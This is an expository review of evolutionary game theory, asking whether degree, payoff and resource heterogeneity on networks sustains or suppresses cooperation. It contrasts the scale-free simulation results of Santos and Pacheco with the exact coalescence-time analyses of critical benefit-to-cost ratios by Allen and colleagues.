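# Does heterogeneity sustain or undermine the evolution of cooperation?

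## The games, the networks and the disagreement

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what everyone else is doing. One of its oldest problems is to explain cooperation, where an agent gives up some of its own payoff so that another benefits. In the simplest models cooperators die out, yet cooperation is common among animals and people, so researchers have often looked for features of a population that would let cooperators survive. One candidate is heterogeneity, meaning differences between agents in how many partners they have, what they earn, what they own, or how they change their behaviour. After two decades of work, researchers still disagree about whether such differences sustain cooperation or undermine it.

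### The games

Most of this work starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player R (the reward), and mutual defection gives each P (the punishment). A player who defects against a cooperator gets T (the temptation), and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player then does better by defecting, whatever the partner does, yet two defectors each get less than two cooperators would. Simulation studies often fix R = 1 and P = 0, and sometimes S = 0 too, so that T alone measures the temptation to defect.

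The donation game is a special case, and most of the exact results concern it. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b larger than c; a defector does nothing. The payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c | −c |
| **Defect** | b | 0 |

Moving from the top row to the bottom one saves exactly c in either column.

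The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which each of N players either puts a fixed amount into a common pot or keeps it. A factor r multiplies the pot, and all players then receive equal shares, whether or not they contributed. A contributor gets back only r/N of each unit it puts in, so for any r between 1 and N the group gains from contributions while each player gains by withholding its own. With five players and r = 3, each player gains 2 if all of them contribute one unit. If one withholds its unit, the multiplied pot is 12 and everyone receives 2.4, so the free-rider gains 2.4 and the other four gain 1.4 each.

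In a well-mixed population, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Suppose a share x of the agents cooperate. In the donation game, a defector then earns bx per meeting on average, and a cooperator earns bx − c. Both meet cooperators at the same rate, so the defector earns c more whatever the value of x. If agents tend to copy whoever earns more, x falls, and the average payoff, (b − c)x, falls with it to zero. When agents always cooperate or always defect, cooperation can survive only if cooperators meet other cooperators more often than defectors meet them, which networks can make happen.

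### How strategies spread

Each agent in these models has a strategy, collects payoffs, and occasionally copies another agent's strategy, without reasoning about the game. The same mathematics describes genes passing to offspring and people imitating those who are successful. The rule for copying, called the update rule, takes a few standard forms.

Under the Fermi rule, agent i picks a neighbour j at random, compares their payoffs πᵢ and πⱼ, and adopts j's strategy with probability

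p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(πⱼ − πᵢ)/K])

where K sets the amount of noise. Equal payoffs give a probability of one half. With K = 0.1, a neighbour who earns 0.1 more gets copied about 73% of the time, and one who earns 0.1 less still gets copied about 27% of the time. As K approaches zero, agents copy only those who do better.

At each step of the Moran process, one individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness (a baseline plus some multiple of its payoff), and its offspring replaces another individual. On a network, the offspring replaces a random neighbour of the parent, and the rule is called birth-death updating. In death-birth updating, a random individual dies first, and its neighbours then compete for the empty site in proportion to their fitness. In social terms, death-birth updating means that a random agent reconsiders its strategy and adopts a neighbour's, favouring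 neighbours who are doing well.

The order of birth and death in each update can determine whether a central position helps or hurts an individual, even before a game creates differences in fitness. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* (Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert, 2013) gives the example of three equally fit individuals in a row. Under birth-death updating, the middle individual is replaced in two steps out of three, because both ends can only send their offspring there. Under death-birth updating, the middle individual's offspring fill the vacancy in two steps out of three, because each end has no other neighbour.

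### Networks, and a rule for regular ones

A network consists of agents and the links between them, and an agent's degree is its number of neighbours. In a regular network every agent has the same degree, such as two on a ring or four on a square grid. A well-mixed population is the extreme case, where every agent is everyone else's neighbour. In a scale-free network the degrees roughly follow a power law, so most agents are leaves with very few neighbours and a few are hubs with many. Modellers usually grow such networks one agent at a time by the Barabási–Albert method, in which each new agent is more likely to link to agents that already have many links.

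In public goods games on a network, each agent typically joins one group centred on itself and one centred on each neighbour. An agent of degree k therefore plays k + 1 games at once, so a hub plays far more games than a leaf.

The best-known result for regular networks dates from 2006. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, showed that under death-birth updating selection favours cooperation when

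b/c > k.

For cooperation to evolve, the ratio of benefit to cost must exceed k, the number of neighbours each agent has. The benefit must therefore be more than twice the cost on a ring and more than four times the cost on a square grid. The derivation assumes a population much larger than k and weak selection, the limit in which game payoffs only slightly affect whom agents copy.

The rule has a short intuitive explanation. When a site falls empty, a cooperator and a defector next to it compete to fill it. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Because strategies spread locally, cooperators tend to sit beside cooperators, and the calculation shows that the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among those k − 1 neighbours than the defector has. That extra neighbour adds b to the cooperator's payoff, but the cooperator loses c for each of its k neighbours, so its net advantage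 is b − ck.

The threshold depends on the update rule. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that the condition becomes b/c > k + 2 if agents may also keep their own strategy, weighing it against their neighbours' in proportion to fitness. Under birth-death updating, no b/c ratio is high enough to favour cooperation. A competing cooperator and defector are adjacent under that rule, so the defector also benefits from the cooperator. Both end up with equally many cooperating neighbours, but only the cooperator bears the cost c.

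In 2006, Ohtsuki and colleagues also tested the rule on random and scale-free networks, using the average degree as k. The rule held approximately, but slightly less well on scale-free networks, which they attributed to the wider variation in degree. These results suggested that this variation required only a modest correction to the rule.

### Four yardsticks

Whether heterogeneity helps cooperation depends on how success is measured. Many simulations measure the final share of cooperators. They usually start with half the agents cooperating, run until the numbers settle, and average over many runs. This measure works at any strength of selection, and it can be used even when cooperators and defectors coexist indefinitely.

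Fixation probability is the chance that a single mutant's strategy eventually takes over the whole population. If payoffs had no influence on copying, a mutant at a random position among N agents would take over with probability 1/N, so selection favours a cooperator whose fixation probability is above 1/N. Another test compares the chance that one cooperator takes over a population of defectors with the chance that one defector takes over a population of cooperators. The two tests give the same result for the donation game under weak selection. On an uneven network, the starting position matters a good deal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) found in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* that a cooperator with more neighbours has a better chance of taking over. Researchers therefore usually average over all starting positions.

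The critical benefit-to-cost ratio is the value of b/c above which selection favours cooperation. On large regular networks with death-birth updating, it is k, the number of neighbours each agent has. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) explains what infinite and negative ratios mean. If the ratio is infinite, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. If it is negative, selection cannot favour cooperation but can favour spite, in which an agent harms its neighbours at a cost to itself. For three agents who all neighbour one another, the critical ratio is −2, so selection favours an agent who gives up 1 to inflict a loss of more than 2.

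Total welfare is the least used of the four measures. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) defines it as the whole population's payoff minus what an outside institution spends on incentives. Welfare and cooperation can move in opposite directions. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) finds cases in the prisoner's dilemma with rewards and punishments where cooperation is high while welfare falls. On uneven networks, even without incentives, the same share of cooperators can produce different total welfare. If a cooperator gives each neighbour a benefit b at a cost c to itself, one with k neighbours adds k(b − c) to the total, so welfare is higher when the cooperators are hubs than when they are leaves.

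### Kinds of heterogeneity

Degree heterogeneity, where some agents have more connections than others, has received most of the attention. Payoff heterogeneity means that agents in the same situation earn different amounts. These differences can be temporary, as in *Heterogeneity in evolutionary games*, where Amaral and Javarone (2020) add small random amounts to the payoffs that are constantly redrawn and average zero. They can also last, as when some people stand to lose more than others from the same illness. Resource heterogeneity means that agents differ in what they own and can contribute, or in how productive their contributions are. The standard public goods game rules it out by giving everyone the same endowment and multiplying every contribution by the same factor.

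Agents may also differ in how they revise their strategies. In *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (Wang, 2026), they differ in how much weight they give their own experience and how many neighbours they consult. Manfredi and colleagues give each agent a different mix of copying successful agents and conforming to the majority.

Results for one kind of heterogeneity do not carry over to another. *The impact of heterogeneity on the co-evolution of cooperation and epidemic spreading* (Noori, Azimi-Tafreshi and Salahshour, 2026) models two kinds in a public goods game in which agents can infect each other and contributing lowers the risk of infection. Differences in how many contacts agents had raised cooperation, because the best-connected agents faced the greatest risk and protected themselves. Differences in how much agents lost by falling ill lowered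 cooperation, because those with little to lose went on free-riding and spreading the disease.

The kinds of heterogeneity also overlap. If an agent's success is the total it earns from all its interactions, a hub with fifty cooperating neighbours earns more than a leaf with one, so uneven degrees produce uneven payoffs. A cooperating hub may also incur fifty times the cost, and it has fifty neighbours who might copy it. A scale-free network therefore differs from a regular one in all these ways at once, unless the modeller takes steps to prevent it.

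### Two opposite consensuses

Studies of how heterogeneity affects cooperation reach three different findings. Some find that an uneven network supports more cooperation than a regular one with the same number of agents and the same average degree, some find no advantage, and others find that the uneven network does worse. The last two are easy to confuse, but if scale-free networks lose their advantage, it does not follow that regular networks do better. "Worse" can also mean either a higher critical ratio, which still allows cooperation when benefits are large, or a negative one, which rules out cooperation however large the benefits are.

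In 2005 Santos and Pacheco reported that cooperation could become dominant on scale-free networks across the whole range of payoffs they examined. A reply published the same year, *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, presented simulations in which the result depended strongly on the dynamics of the game. The view that these networks favour cooperation still spread. *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2007) called them "extremely potent promoters of cooperation", and Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues wrote in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013) of "overwhelming evidence" that social heterogeneity promotes cooperation in two-player dilemmas. Maciejewski and colleagues described an "emerging consensus" that uneven networks are more conducive to cooperation, but showed that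 the advantage depends on how one counts payoffs. *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks* (2014) concluded, from simulations of agents that remember past payoffs, that uneven degrees are neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation.

More recent papers report a consensus in the opposite direction. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, refer to the "conventional view that degree heterogeneity inhibits cooperative behavior". Wang's 2026 paper describes a "prevailing consensus" that structural heterogeneity suppresses cooperation, and tries to overturn it by varying how agents revise their strategies. Zhao, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information*, cite work showing that the critical ratio rises from regular to random to scale-free networks of the same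 size and average degree. Amaral and Javarone take neither side, calling the relation "nontrivial" because some authors found that heterogeneity supports cooperation and others did not. Their own payoff perturbations could help or harm cooperation, depending on where they occurred.

The later view has not replaced the earlier one. In February 2026, Noori and colleagues still cited it as known that heterogeneous networks promote cooperation. They add up each agent's payoffs, use the Fermi rule and report the share of cooperators. The three recent papers that describe heterogeneous networks as a hindrance all average each agent's payoffs over its interactions, assume weak selection and study fixation. The two statements of consensus come from different assumptions, so each side can be right about its own models.

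## The case that uneven networks sustain cooperation

The view that uneven networks sustain cooperation rests largely on simulations that Francisco Santos, Jorge Pacheco and Tom Lenaerts published in 2005 and 2006. In their models, an agent's success was its total earnings, and agents copied neighbours who had earned more. Cooperation then survived at levels of temptation to defect that eliminated it on regular networks. They explained that hubs tend to end up cooperating and that their neighbours copy them.

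### The simulations

Santos and Pacheco's 2005 simulations used the prisoner's dilemma with R = 1 and P = S = 0, on scale-free networks where agents had four neighbours on average. Some networks were grown by the Barabási–Albert method, and others by a variant in which each newcomer links to both ends of an existing link, which creates many triangles. In their review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth (2007) compared the results with those for a square grid, where every agent also has four neighbours. On the grid, cooperators died out once T passed about 1.1, even at the noise level most favourable to cooperation. On both kinds of scale-free network, the share of cooperators stayed high over the whole range of T, and it was highest on the networks with many triangles.

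That comparison mixes two update rules, since the grid results come from the Fermi rule and the scale-free results do not. Santos and Pacheco also tried their own rule on rings where each agent had the same number of nearby neighbours. Cooperators could survive on these rings with four to about 64 neighbours, but the range of T they could withstand shrank as the number of neighbours grew. Szabó and Fáth report that additional links instead raised the share of cooperators on scale-free networks.

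In a broader 2006 study, *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts kept R = 1 and P = 0 but varied both T (from 0 to 2) and S (from −1 to 1). This range includes two milder dilemmas besides the prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game (T > 1 > S > 0), a player earns more by doing the opposite of what the partner does. In the stag hunt (1 > T > 0 > S), a player earns more by cooperating as long as the partner cooperates too.

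Each network had 10,000 agents. In every generation all linked pairs played once, and then all agents revised their strategies simultaneously. Agent x picked a random neighbour y and, if y had earned more, copied y's strategy with probability

(π_y − π_x) / (k · D)

where π_x and π_y are the two agents' total payoffs, k is the larger of their two degrees, and D is the largest difference between any two payoffs in the game. Agents never copied a neighbour who had earned less. The researchers let each run settle for 10,000 generations, measured the share of cooperators over the next 1,000, and averaged over 100 runs.

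| Network | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | Cooperators die out | Cooperators and defectors coexist |
| Mildly uneven degrees | Cooperators resist defectors in part of the range | Cooperators hold out to higher T |
| Scale-free, links shuffled | Both strategies coexist over a wider range | Cooperators dominate at every T |
| Scale-free, Barabási–Albert | Cooperators withstand every T, if S is not too negative | Defectors die out |

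The well-mixed population is a weak baseline, because each agent has 9,999 partners and cooperators cannot cluster. Any sparse network might improve on it, whether or not the network is uneven. Comparing the other three networks is fairer, since agents in all of them have four partners on average. Among these, cooperation increased from the mildly uneven networks to the scale-free ones. The pattern persisted in populations ten times larger and when agents revised their strategies one at a time.

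The researchers made the shuffled scale-free networks by repeatedly swapping the ends of pairs of links in Barabási–Albert networks. This leaves every agent's degree unchanged but removes any pattern in who is linked to whom. In the original networks, the oldest agents have the most links and tend to be linked to one another. Shuffling broke up these links between hubs, and cooperation fell. Uneven degrees therefore account for only part of the effect, and links among hubs account for much of the rest.

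### Why hubs end up cooperating

Unequal degrees allow a cooperator to earn more than a defector in equally bad company. Take a cooperator with N₁ neighbours and a defector with N₂, and suppose that each of them has d defecting neighbours. Santos and colleagues write their totals as

cooperator: (N₁ − d) + S·d

defector: (N₂ − d)·T

If a cooperator and a defector each have two defecting neighbours and the same total number of neighbours, the defector always earns more in a prisoner's dilemma. But if the cooperator has ten neighbours and the defector has four, with payoffs R = 1, S = 0, T = 1.5 and P = 0, the cooperator earns 8 and the defector earns 3.

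The agent with ten neighbours could also be a defector, and it would then earn even more at first. But as its neighbours copy it, they become defectors too, and it loses the cooperators it was exploiting. A cooperating hub gains from being copied, because each neighbour who becomes a cooperator adds to its income.

Suppose a hub has ten leaves with no other neighbours, and R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = 1.5. Five of the leaves cooperate at the start. Under the rule above, the probability of copying is the payoff gap divided by 10 × 1.5 = 15.

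| | Cooperating hub | Defecting hub |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's payoff at the start | 5 | 7.5 |
| Payoff of a cooperating leaf | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff of a defecting leaf | 1.5 | 0 |
| Chance that a leaf of the other strategy copies the hub | 3.5/15, or 23% | 7.5/15, or 50% |
| Final state of the leaves | All cooperate | All defect |
| Hub's payoff at the end | 10 | 0 |

The defecting hub starts with the higher payoff and converts its leaves faster, which makes its payoff fall faster. After one generation, it has lost on average half of its cooperating leaves and half of its payoff. The cooperating hub gains about one cooperating leaf in the same time, and each new cooperator makes the remaining defectors more likely to copy the hub.

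A hub that earns nothing still keeps its strategy if none of its neighbours earns more. Floría, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2008), in *Social Network Reciprocity as a Phase Transition in Evolutionary Cooperation*, worked out the exact behaviour of an isolated star, a hub whose neighbours (leaves) have no other links. A defecting hub on such a star never changes strategy, because no leaf can earn more than it does. For the hub to change, it needs a neighbour that earns more through links to other nodes, most likely another hub.

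Suppose the two hubs in the example are neighbours. Once the leaves have adopted their hubs' strategies, the cooperating hub earns 10 and the defecting hub earns 1.5, all of it from the cooperating hub. The defecting hub now has eleven neighbours, so it picks the cooperating hub one time in eleven and then copies it with probability 8.5/16.5. It therefore has a nearly 5% chance of switching to cooperation in each generation, and takes about 21 generations to switch on average. The cooperating hub doesn't switch in the meantime, because none of its neighbours earns more than it does.

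The cooperating hub is at greater risk of switching to defection at the beginning, when the defecting hub's payoff is still high. With five cooperating leaves each, the defecting hub earns 9 (including 1.5 from the other hub) and the cooperating hub earns 5. But the cooperating hub has eleven neighbours and rarely picks the defecting hub to copy, so its chance of switching in the first generation is only about 2%. Meanwhile, each cooperating leaf of the defecting hub has no one else to copy and switches with a probability of 55%. The defecting hub therefore usually turns its own leaves into defectors, and loses the payoff it got from them, before the cooperating hub imitates it.

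Szabó and Fáth illustrate the same contest by simulating a cooperating hub linked to a defecting hub, each with 49 other neighbours, at T = 1.5. The neighbours occasionally adopted a strategy from one another at random, to represent the influence of the rest of the network. Over 1,000 runs under the Fermi rule, cooperation rose on average around the cooperating hub and fell around the defecting one, until the cooperating hub had the highest payoff. They note that this requires hubs with many neighbours and not too much random copying. A small difference in the hubs' degrees does not change the outcome.

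A newly converted hub may still revert to defection. In the ten-leaf example, it earns 1 from the other hub, while each of its defecting leaves now earns 1.5 from it. The leaves will not copy the hub until it has a second cooperating neighbour, and the hub may copy one of them instead. Its prospects are better in the simulated networks, where leaves can copy cooperation from other neighbours. Every newcomer to a Barabási–Albert network with a mean degree of four makes two links, so it has a neighbour besides the hub.

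The exact results for the star also help explain why S mattered more than T in the 2006 simulations. By the formula of Floría and colleagues, a cooperating hub with ten leaves and S = 0 converts all of them for any T between 1 and 2 if at least two leaves cooperate at the start. With S = −1, at least six must cooperate at the start. Raising T slightly increases each defecting leaf's payoff, but a negative S reduces the hub's payoff for every defector around it. Santos and colleagues likewise found that scale-free networks largely neutralised the temptation to defect, while the loss from being exploited remained a strong deterrent to cooperation.

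### Cooperators in one cluster

If hubs sustain cooperation, the agents that cooperate permanently should be around them. Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues, in *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies* (2007), looked for these agents in simulations with the same copying rule and P = S = 0. They compared Barabási–Albert networks with random networks, whose degrees vary only mildly. Both kinds of network had 4,000 agents and a mean degree of four, so this comparison isolates the effect of how links are arranged better than a comparison with a well-mixed population does.

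After each run settled, the researchers tracked every agent for another 10,000 generations. Some agents always cooperated ("pure cooperators"), some always defected, and the rest switched back and forth. For a wide range of T, the switching agents were the largest group, so many agents kept changing strategy even when the overall share of cooperators was steady.

On the scale-free networks, the pure cooperators always formed a single connected cluster that included the hubs. On the random networks, they split into several clusters over a wide range of T. Splitting exposes cooperators because a larger proportion of them then border fluctuating agents, who defect part of the time. As T rose, permanent cooperation collapsed abruptly on the random networks, and at T = 2 the chance of finding any cluster of pure cooperators dropped to zero. On the scale-free networks, the cluster lost its outer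 members gradually, and some of it survived even beyond T = 2. However, the scale-free networks had more pure cooperators than the random ones only from moderate values of T upwards, not in the mildest dilemmas.

Comparing payoffs shows why hubs make such a cluster durable. With S = 0, a cooperator with m cooperating neighbours earns m, and a defector with n cooperating neighbours earns nT. The cooperator has no reason to copy the defector unless the defector earns more, which requires n > m/T. At T = 1.5, a cooperating hub with 30 cooperating neighbours has no reason to copy a defector with 20 or fewer. For a cooperator with only three cooperating neighbours, that limit falls to two. Hubs also connect small loops of cooperators that would otherwise be separate.

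Shuffled networks are a useful check because they keep the hubs but not the links between them. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues repeated the analysis on such networks in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs* (2009), again with 4,000 agents and a mean degree of four. Cooperation persisted to higher T than on random networks but was less robust than on Barabási–Albert networks. Agents with many neighbours were still the most likely to cooperate. But the pure cooperators now sometimes formed more than one cluster, and there were fewer of them than on either of the other networks. Between T = 1.2 and T = 1.9, fluctuating agents made up most of the population and accounted for most of the cooperation.

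Floría and colleagues proved that a population can fluctuate in this way indefinitely. In their model, two hubs, one cooperating and one defecting, are both linked to every member of a large group but not to each other. The cooperating hub also has some loyal cooperators of its own. If the group members have no links among themselves and S = 0, two loyal cooperators are enough to keep both hubs from ever changing strategy. The group members keep copying one hub and then the other. When the group is very large compared with the number of loyal cooperators, the share of cooperators in it settles near 1/(T + 1), or 40% at T = 1.5. A defecting hub can therefore last forever if it isn't linked to a richer cooperator, which is another reason links between hubs matter. Even so, the cooperating hub sustains a good deal of cooperation in the group, where cooperation would otherwise vanish.

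Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, later described the effect at the level of the whole population. On networks where individuals have similar numbers of neighbours, the prisoner's dilemma behaves like a game in which cooperators and defectors coexist. On uneven networks it behaves more like a coordination game, where a strategy that is common enough tends to become more common still, so the starting mix matters. The simulations of 2005 to 2009 generally began with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. They therefore tested whether an established group of cooperators can survive and expand, which is easier than for a single cooperator to invade a population of defectors.

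In *Social diversity promotes the emergence of cooperation in public goods games*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2008) extended the argument from games between pairs to games played in groups. In 2026, Manfredi and colleagues again found cooperators occupying the hubs.

### What the argument assumes

Hubs are influential in these models because each agent's score is the sum of its payoffs from all its games. In the ten-leaf example, the cooperating hub earns 10 and each of its leaves earns 1, but all of them earn 1 per game. If agents compared earnings per game, the hub would look no more successful than its leaves. Szabó and Fáth already mention simulations in which dividing payoffs by the number of partners removed most of the gain in cooperation.

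Players also lose no payoff just for taking part in a game. A defecting hub surrounded by defectors earns zero however many games it plays, and when S = 0 a cooperating hub loses nothing to the defectors around it. If a fixed amount were subtracted for each game, the hub would lose ten times as much as a leaf because it plays ten times as many games.

Agents change their strategy only by copying a neighbour who earned more. Santos and colleagues obtained similar results with other formulas for the probability of copying, but agents still never copied anyone who was doing worse. Szabó and Fáth question whether the mechanism would still work if agents instead worked out their own best reply, which in a prisoner's dilemma is always to defect.

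Finally, payoffs strongly influence copying, and the network never changes. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts named both conditions in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (2006), where they let agents change their links as well as their strategies. In the earlier simulations, a leaf exploited by a defecting hub can become a defector but cannot cut its link to the hub.

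## The case that uneven networks hold cooperation back

The opposing case rests mainly on mathematics. Allen and colleagues found an exact formula for the critical benefit-to-cost ratio on any network under weak selection. Earlier exact results covered only regular networks and a few special cases. They used the formula to show that selection can never favour cooperation on a star, and to calculate the ratio for 1.3 million random networks. In every random network where selection could favour cooperation, the critical ratio was above the mean degree, which is the average number of partners. On a large regular network the critical ratio is about equal to the degree, so none of the random networks had a lower critical ratio than a large regular network with the same mean degree.

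Unlike the simulations of 2005 and 2006, their main model uses death-birth updating, weak selection and averaged payoffs, and starts with a single cooperator in a random position. In the donation game, an agent therefore earns b times the share of its neighbours who cooperate, minus c if it cooperates itself.

### Tracing strategies back to their source

Under weak selection, chance determines almost entirely where the cooperators are. Allen and colleagues therefore first worked out how strategies would spread if payoffs had no influence. They then asked whether the payoffs in the resulting arrangements would give cooperators a slight advantage or disadvantage.

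Without any influence from payoffs, an agent who revises its strategy copies a random neighbour. That neighbour had earlier copied one of its own neighbours, and so on, so the history of a strategy, traced backwards, is a random walk on the network. The walks of any two agents eventually meet at a common source. The average time this takes is called their coalescence time, written τᵢⱼ for agents i and j, and it satisfies

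τᵢⱼ = 1 + ½ (average of τₖⱼ over i's neighbours k) + ½ (average of τᵢₖ over j's neighbours k)

with τᵢᵢ = 0. At each step, one of the two walkers, chosen at random, moves to a neighbour. The coalescence time also equals the expected time that the two agents spend with different strategies before one strategy takes over. Agents with a short coalescence time are therefore alike for most of the process.

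There is one such equation for every pair of agents, so a population of 1,000 has 499,500. Solving them used to be slow on large, dense networks. McAvoy (2026), in *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time*, gives a method that solves them for a network of 2,312 people in about three minutes on a laptop.

### Rivals two steps away

When an agent revises its strategy, its neighbours compete to be copied. Two neighbours of the same agent are two steps apart, so a cooperator's rivals are the agents it can reach by a two-step walk. Cooperation spreads if a cooperator earns more, on average, than these rivals.

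Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average coalescence times between the two ends of random walks of one, two and three steps, where agents with more neighbours are proportionally more likely to be the starting point. Let T be the expected time until one strategy takes over. Agents n steps apart then have the same strategy for a time T − tₙ, and the payoffs over the whole process are

cooperator: b(T − t₁) − cT

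agent two steps away: b(T − t₃) − c(T − t₂)

The cooperator pays the cost throughout and receives the benefit while its neighbours cooperate. Its rival pays only while it cooperates too, and benefits while its own neighbours cooperate. Those neighbours are three steps from the original cooperator. T cancels when one line is subtracted from the other, and the cooperator comes out ahead if b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂. When t₃ is larger than t₁, the critical ratio is therefore

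(b/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁)

The denominator measures how much more often a cooperator has cooperating neighbours than its rival does. If it is zero, the ratio is infinite, and if it is negative, the ratio is negative too.

For a regular network of N agents with k neighbours each, the formula becomes (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). This is 4.3 on a square grid of 100 agents, and it approaches k as the population grows, in agreement with the rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) had already proved that rule for large regular networks. Even on a regular network, selection cannot favour cooperation if each agent neighbours at least half the population, because N/k − 2 is then zero or negative.

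### Why a star never favours cooperation

On a star, every step of a walk goes between the hub and a leaf, so a walk of one or three steps always has the hub at one end and a leaf at the other. All leaves are in the same position, so t₃ = t₁. A cooperator therefore receives no more benefit than its rivals to offset its extra cost, and the critical ratio is infinite. With ten leaves, for example, t₁ = t₃ = 29/11 and t₂ = 18/11.

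A leaf that revises its strategy can copy only the hub, and does so whatever the hub earns. When the hub revises, the leaves compete to be copied. All of them receive the same benefit from the hub, but cooperating leaves earn c less than defecting ones. Payoffs therefore affect only the hub's updates, where cooperating leaves are at a disadvantage. This holds even with summed payoffs, because each leaf plays only one game. Under the copying rule of Santos and colleagues, by contrast, a cooperating hub could convert its defecting leaves.

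The same argument applies to any population made up of two groups in which each agent is linked to everyone in the other group and no one in its own.

### A million random networks

Allen and colleagues generated the 1.3 million random networks, each with 100 to 150 agents, by ten methods, including the Barabási–Albert method. About 71% had a positive critical ratio. They also checked every connected network of up to seven agents, and again every positive ratio exceeded the mean degree. Of the 853 networks with seven agents, 400 had a positive ratio.

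The 29% of random networks without a positive critical ratio are weaker evidence against unevenness than they seem, because a network can lack one just from having too many links. *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Block Models* (Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, 2018) studies networks where every pair of agents has the same chance of being neighbours. The critical ratio turns negative once that chance exceeds one half, even though agents in these networks have similar numbers of neighbours.

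To separate the two effects, one can hold the mean degree fixed and vary only the spread. Fotouhi and colleagues derived an approximation that makes this possible:

(b/c)* ≈ (N − 2v) / (N/k̄ − 2v)

where k̄ is the mean degree and v is the average of the squared degrees divided by k̄². On a regular network v is 1, and it grows as degrees become more unequal. Suppose that 90 of 100 agents have two neighbours and the other ten have 22. The mean degree is four, as on a square grid, but v is 3.25 and the critical ratio is about 5.1, compared with 4.3 on the grid. In a population of 10,000 with the same proportions, the difference almost disappears, and both ratios are about 4.0.

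By this approximation, uneven degrees harm cooperation most in small or dense populations. With 100 agents, a regular network stops supporting cooperation when each agent has 50 neighbours. An uneven network with v = 2 stops supporting it when agents have an average of 25 neighbours.

Other approximations give hubs more weight. Li and colleagues used thresholds based on the mean or harmonic mean of the degrees, while Tomohiko Konno proposed the average degree of a random neighbour. On an uneven network, Konno's figure exceeds the mean degree at any population size, because hubs are neighbours of many agents. Allen and colleagues found Konno's approximation reasonable for many of their random networks, but networks with the same value could have quite different critical ratios.

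They also calculated the ratio for several real social networks. The last column below gives the ratio from the formula for regular networks, using each network's size and mean degree.

| Network | People | Mean degree | Critical ratio | Regular network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and coworkers in the Framingham Heart Study | 5,253 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Facebook contacts | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
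| Co-authors in physics | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

All three networks do worse than their regular counterparts, by margins ranging from almost nothing to about 22%. Cooperation is somewhat harder on these networks but still possible.

The gaps probably also reflect who is linked to whom. Allen and colleagues found six-agent networks with the same degree sequence but different critical ratios. McAvoy compared an email network of 986 people with 100 rewired versions in which everyone kept the same number of contacts. The real network's critical ratio was about 5% higher than every rewired version's, so its arrangement of links hindered cooperation. But in simulations by Poncela and colleagues, the original arrangement helped cooperation.

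### Groups of equal size

Uneven degrees also arise when a population consists of groups of different sizes. Allen and colleagues modelled a population spread over islands, where everyone interacts with everyone else but ties are weaker between islands than within them. Agents on a large island have more close neighbours than agents on a small one. Their results suggest that, for a given number of islands, cooperation does best when the islands are equal in size and migration between them is rare.

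Even small inequalities can be costly. For 20 agents on two islands, in the limit of very rare migration, their formula gives these values:

| Island sizes | Critical ratio |
|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 81 |
| 11 and 9 | 102 |
| 12 and 8 | 422 |
| 13 and 7 | Negative |

A ratio of 81 is already hard to meet, and it is this high because each island is itself a well-mixed population. The ratio is much lower when the groups are smaller. It is 3.9 with five islands of four agents each, and 1 with ten islands of two, so any cooperation that produces a net benefit can spread there.

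The researchers proved that equal sizes are best for three and four islands when migration is very rare. For two islands, they showed that a small departure from equality raises the ratio at any migration rate. They conjecture that equality is best for any number of islands.

### Uneven networks that do well

Allen and colleagues also found highly uneven networks that support cooperation. Linking the hubs of two identical stars lowers the critical ratio from infinity to 5/2 when the stars have many leaves, and to about 2.7 when each has ten. Linking a leaf of one star to a leaf of the other gives 14/5, and linking a leaf to the other star's hub gives 3.

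The new link creates competition between the stars. Within each star, cooperating leaves still do worse than defecting ones, but leaves copy their hub, so each star tends towards a single strategy. Suppose one star consists of cooperators and the other of defectors. The cooperating hub earns nearly b − c and the defecting hub almost nothing. When the defecting hub revises its strategy, it is therefore more likely to copy the cooperating hub than any one of its own leaves, whereas the cooperating hub is less likely to copy the defecting hub than any one of its own leaves. Cooperation is more likely than defection to spread across the link.

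Two joined stars have a mean degree of about 2, so at 5/2 they still do worse than a large ring, where the ratio is 2. More stars improve the result. For m stars with many leaves each and links between all the hubs, the critical ratio is

(3m − 1) / (2m − 2)

This equals 2 for three stars and 1.83 for four, and it approaches 3/2 as the number of stars grows, while the mean degree remains about 2. With four or more stars, these networks are therefore better for cooperation than a ring, although their degrees are extremely unequal.

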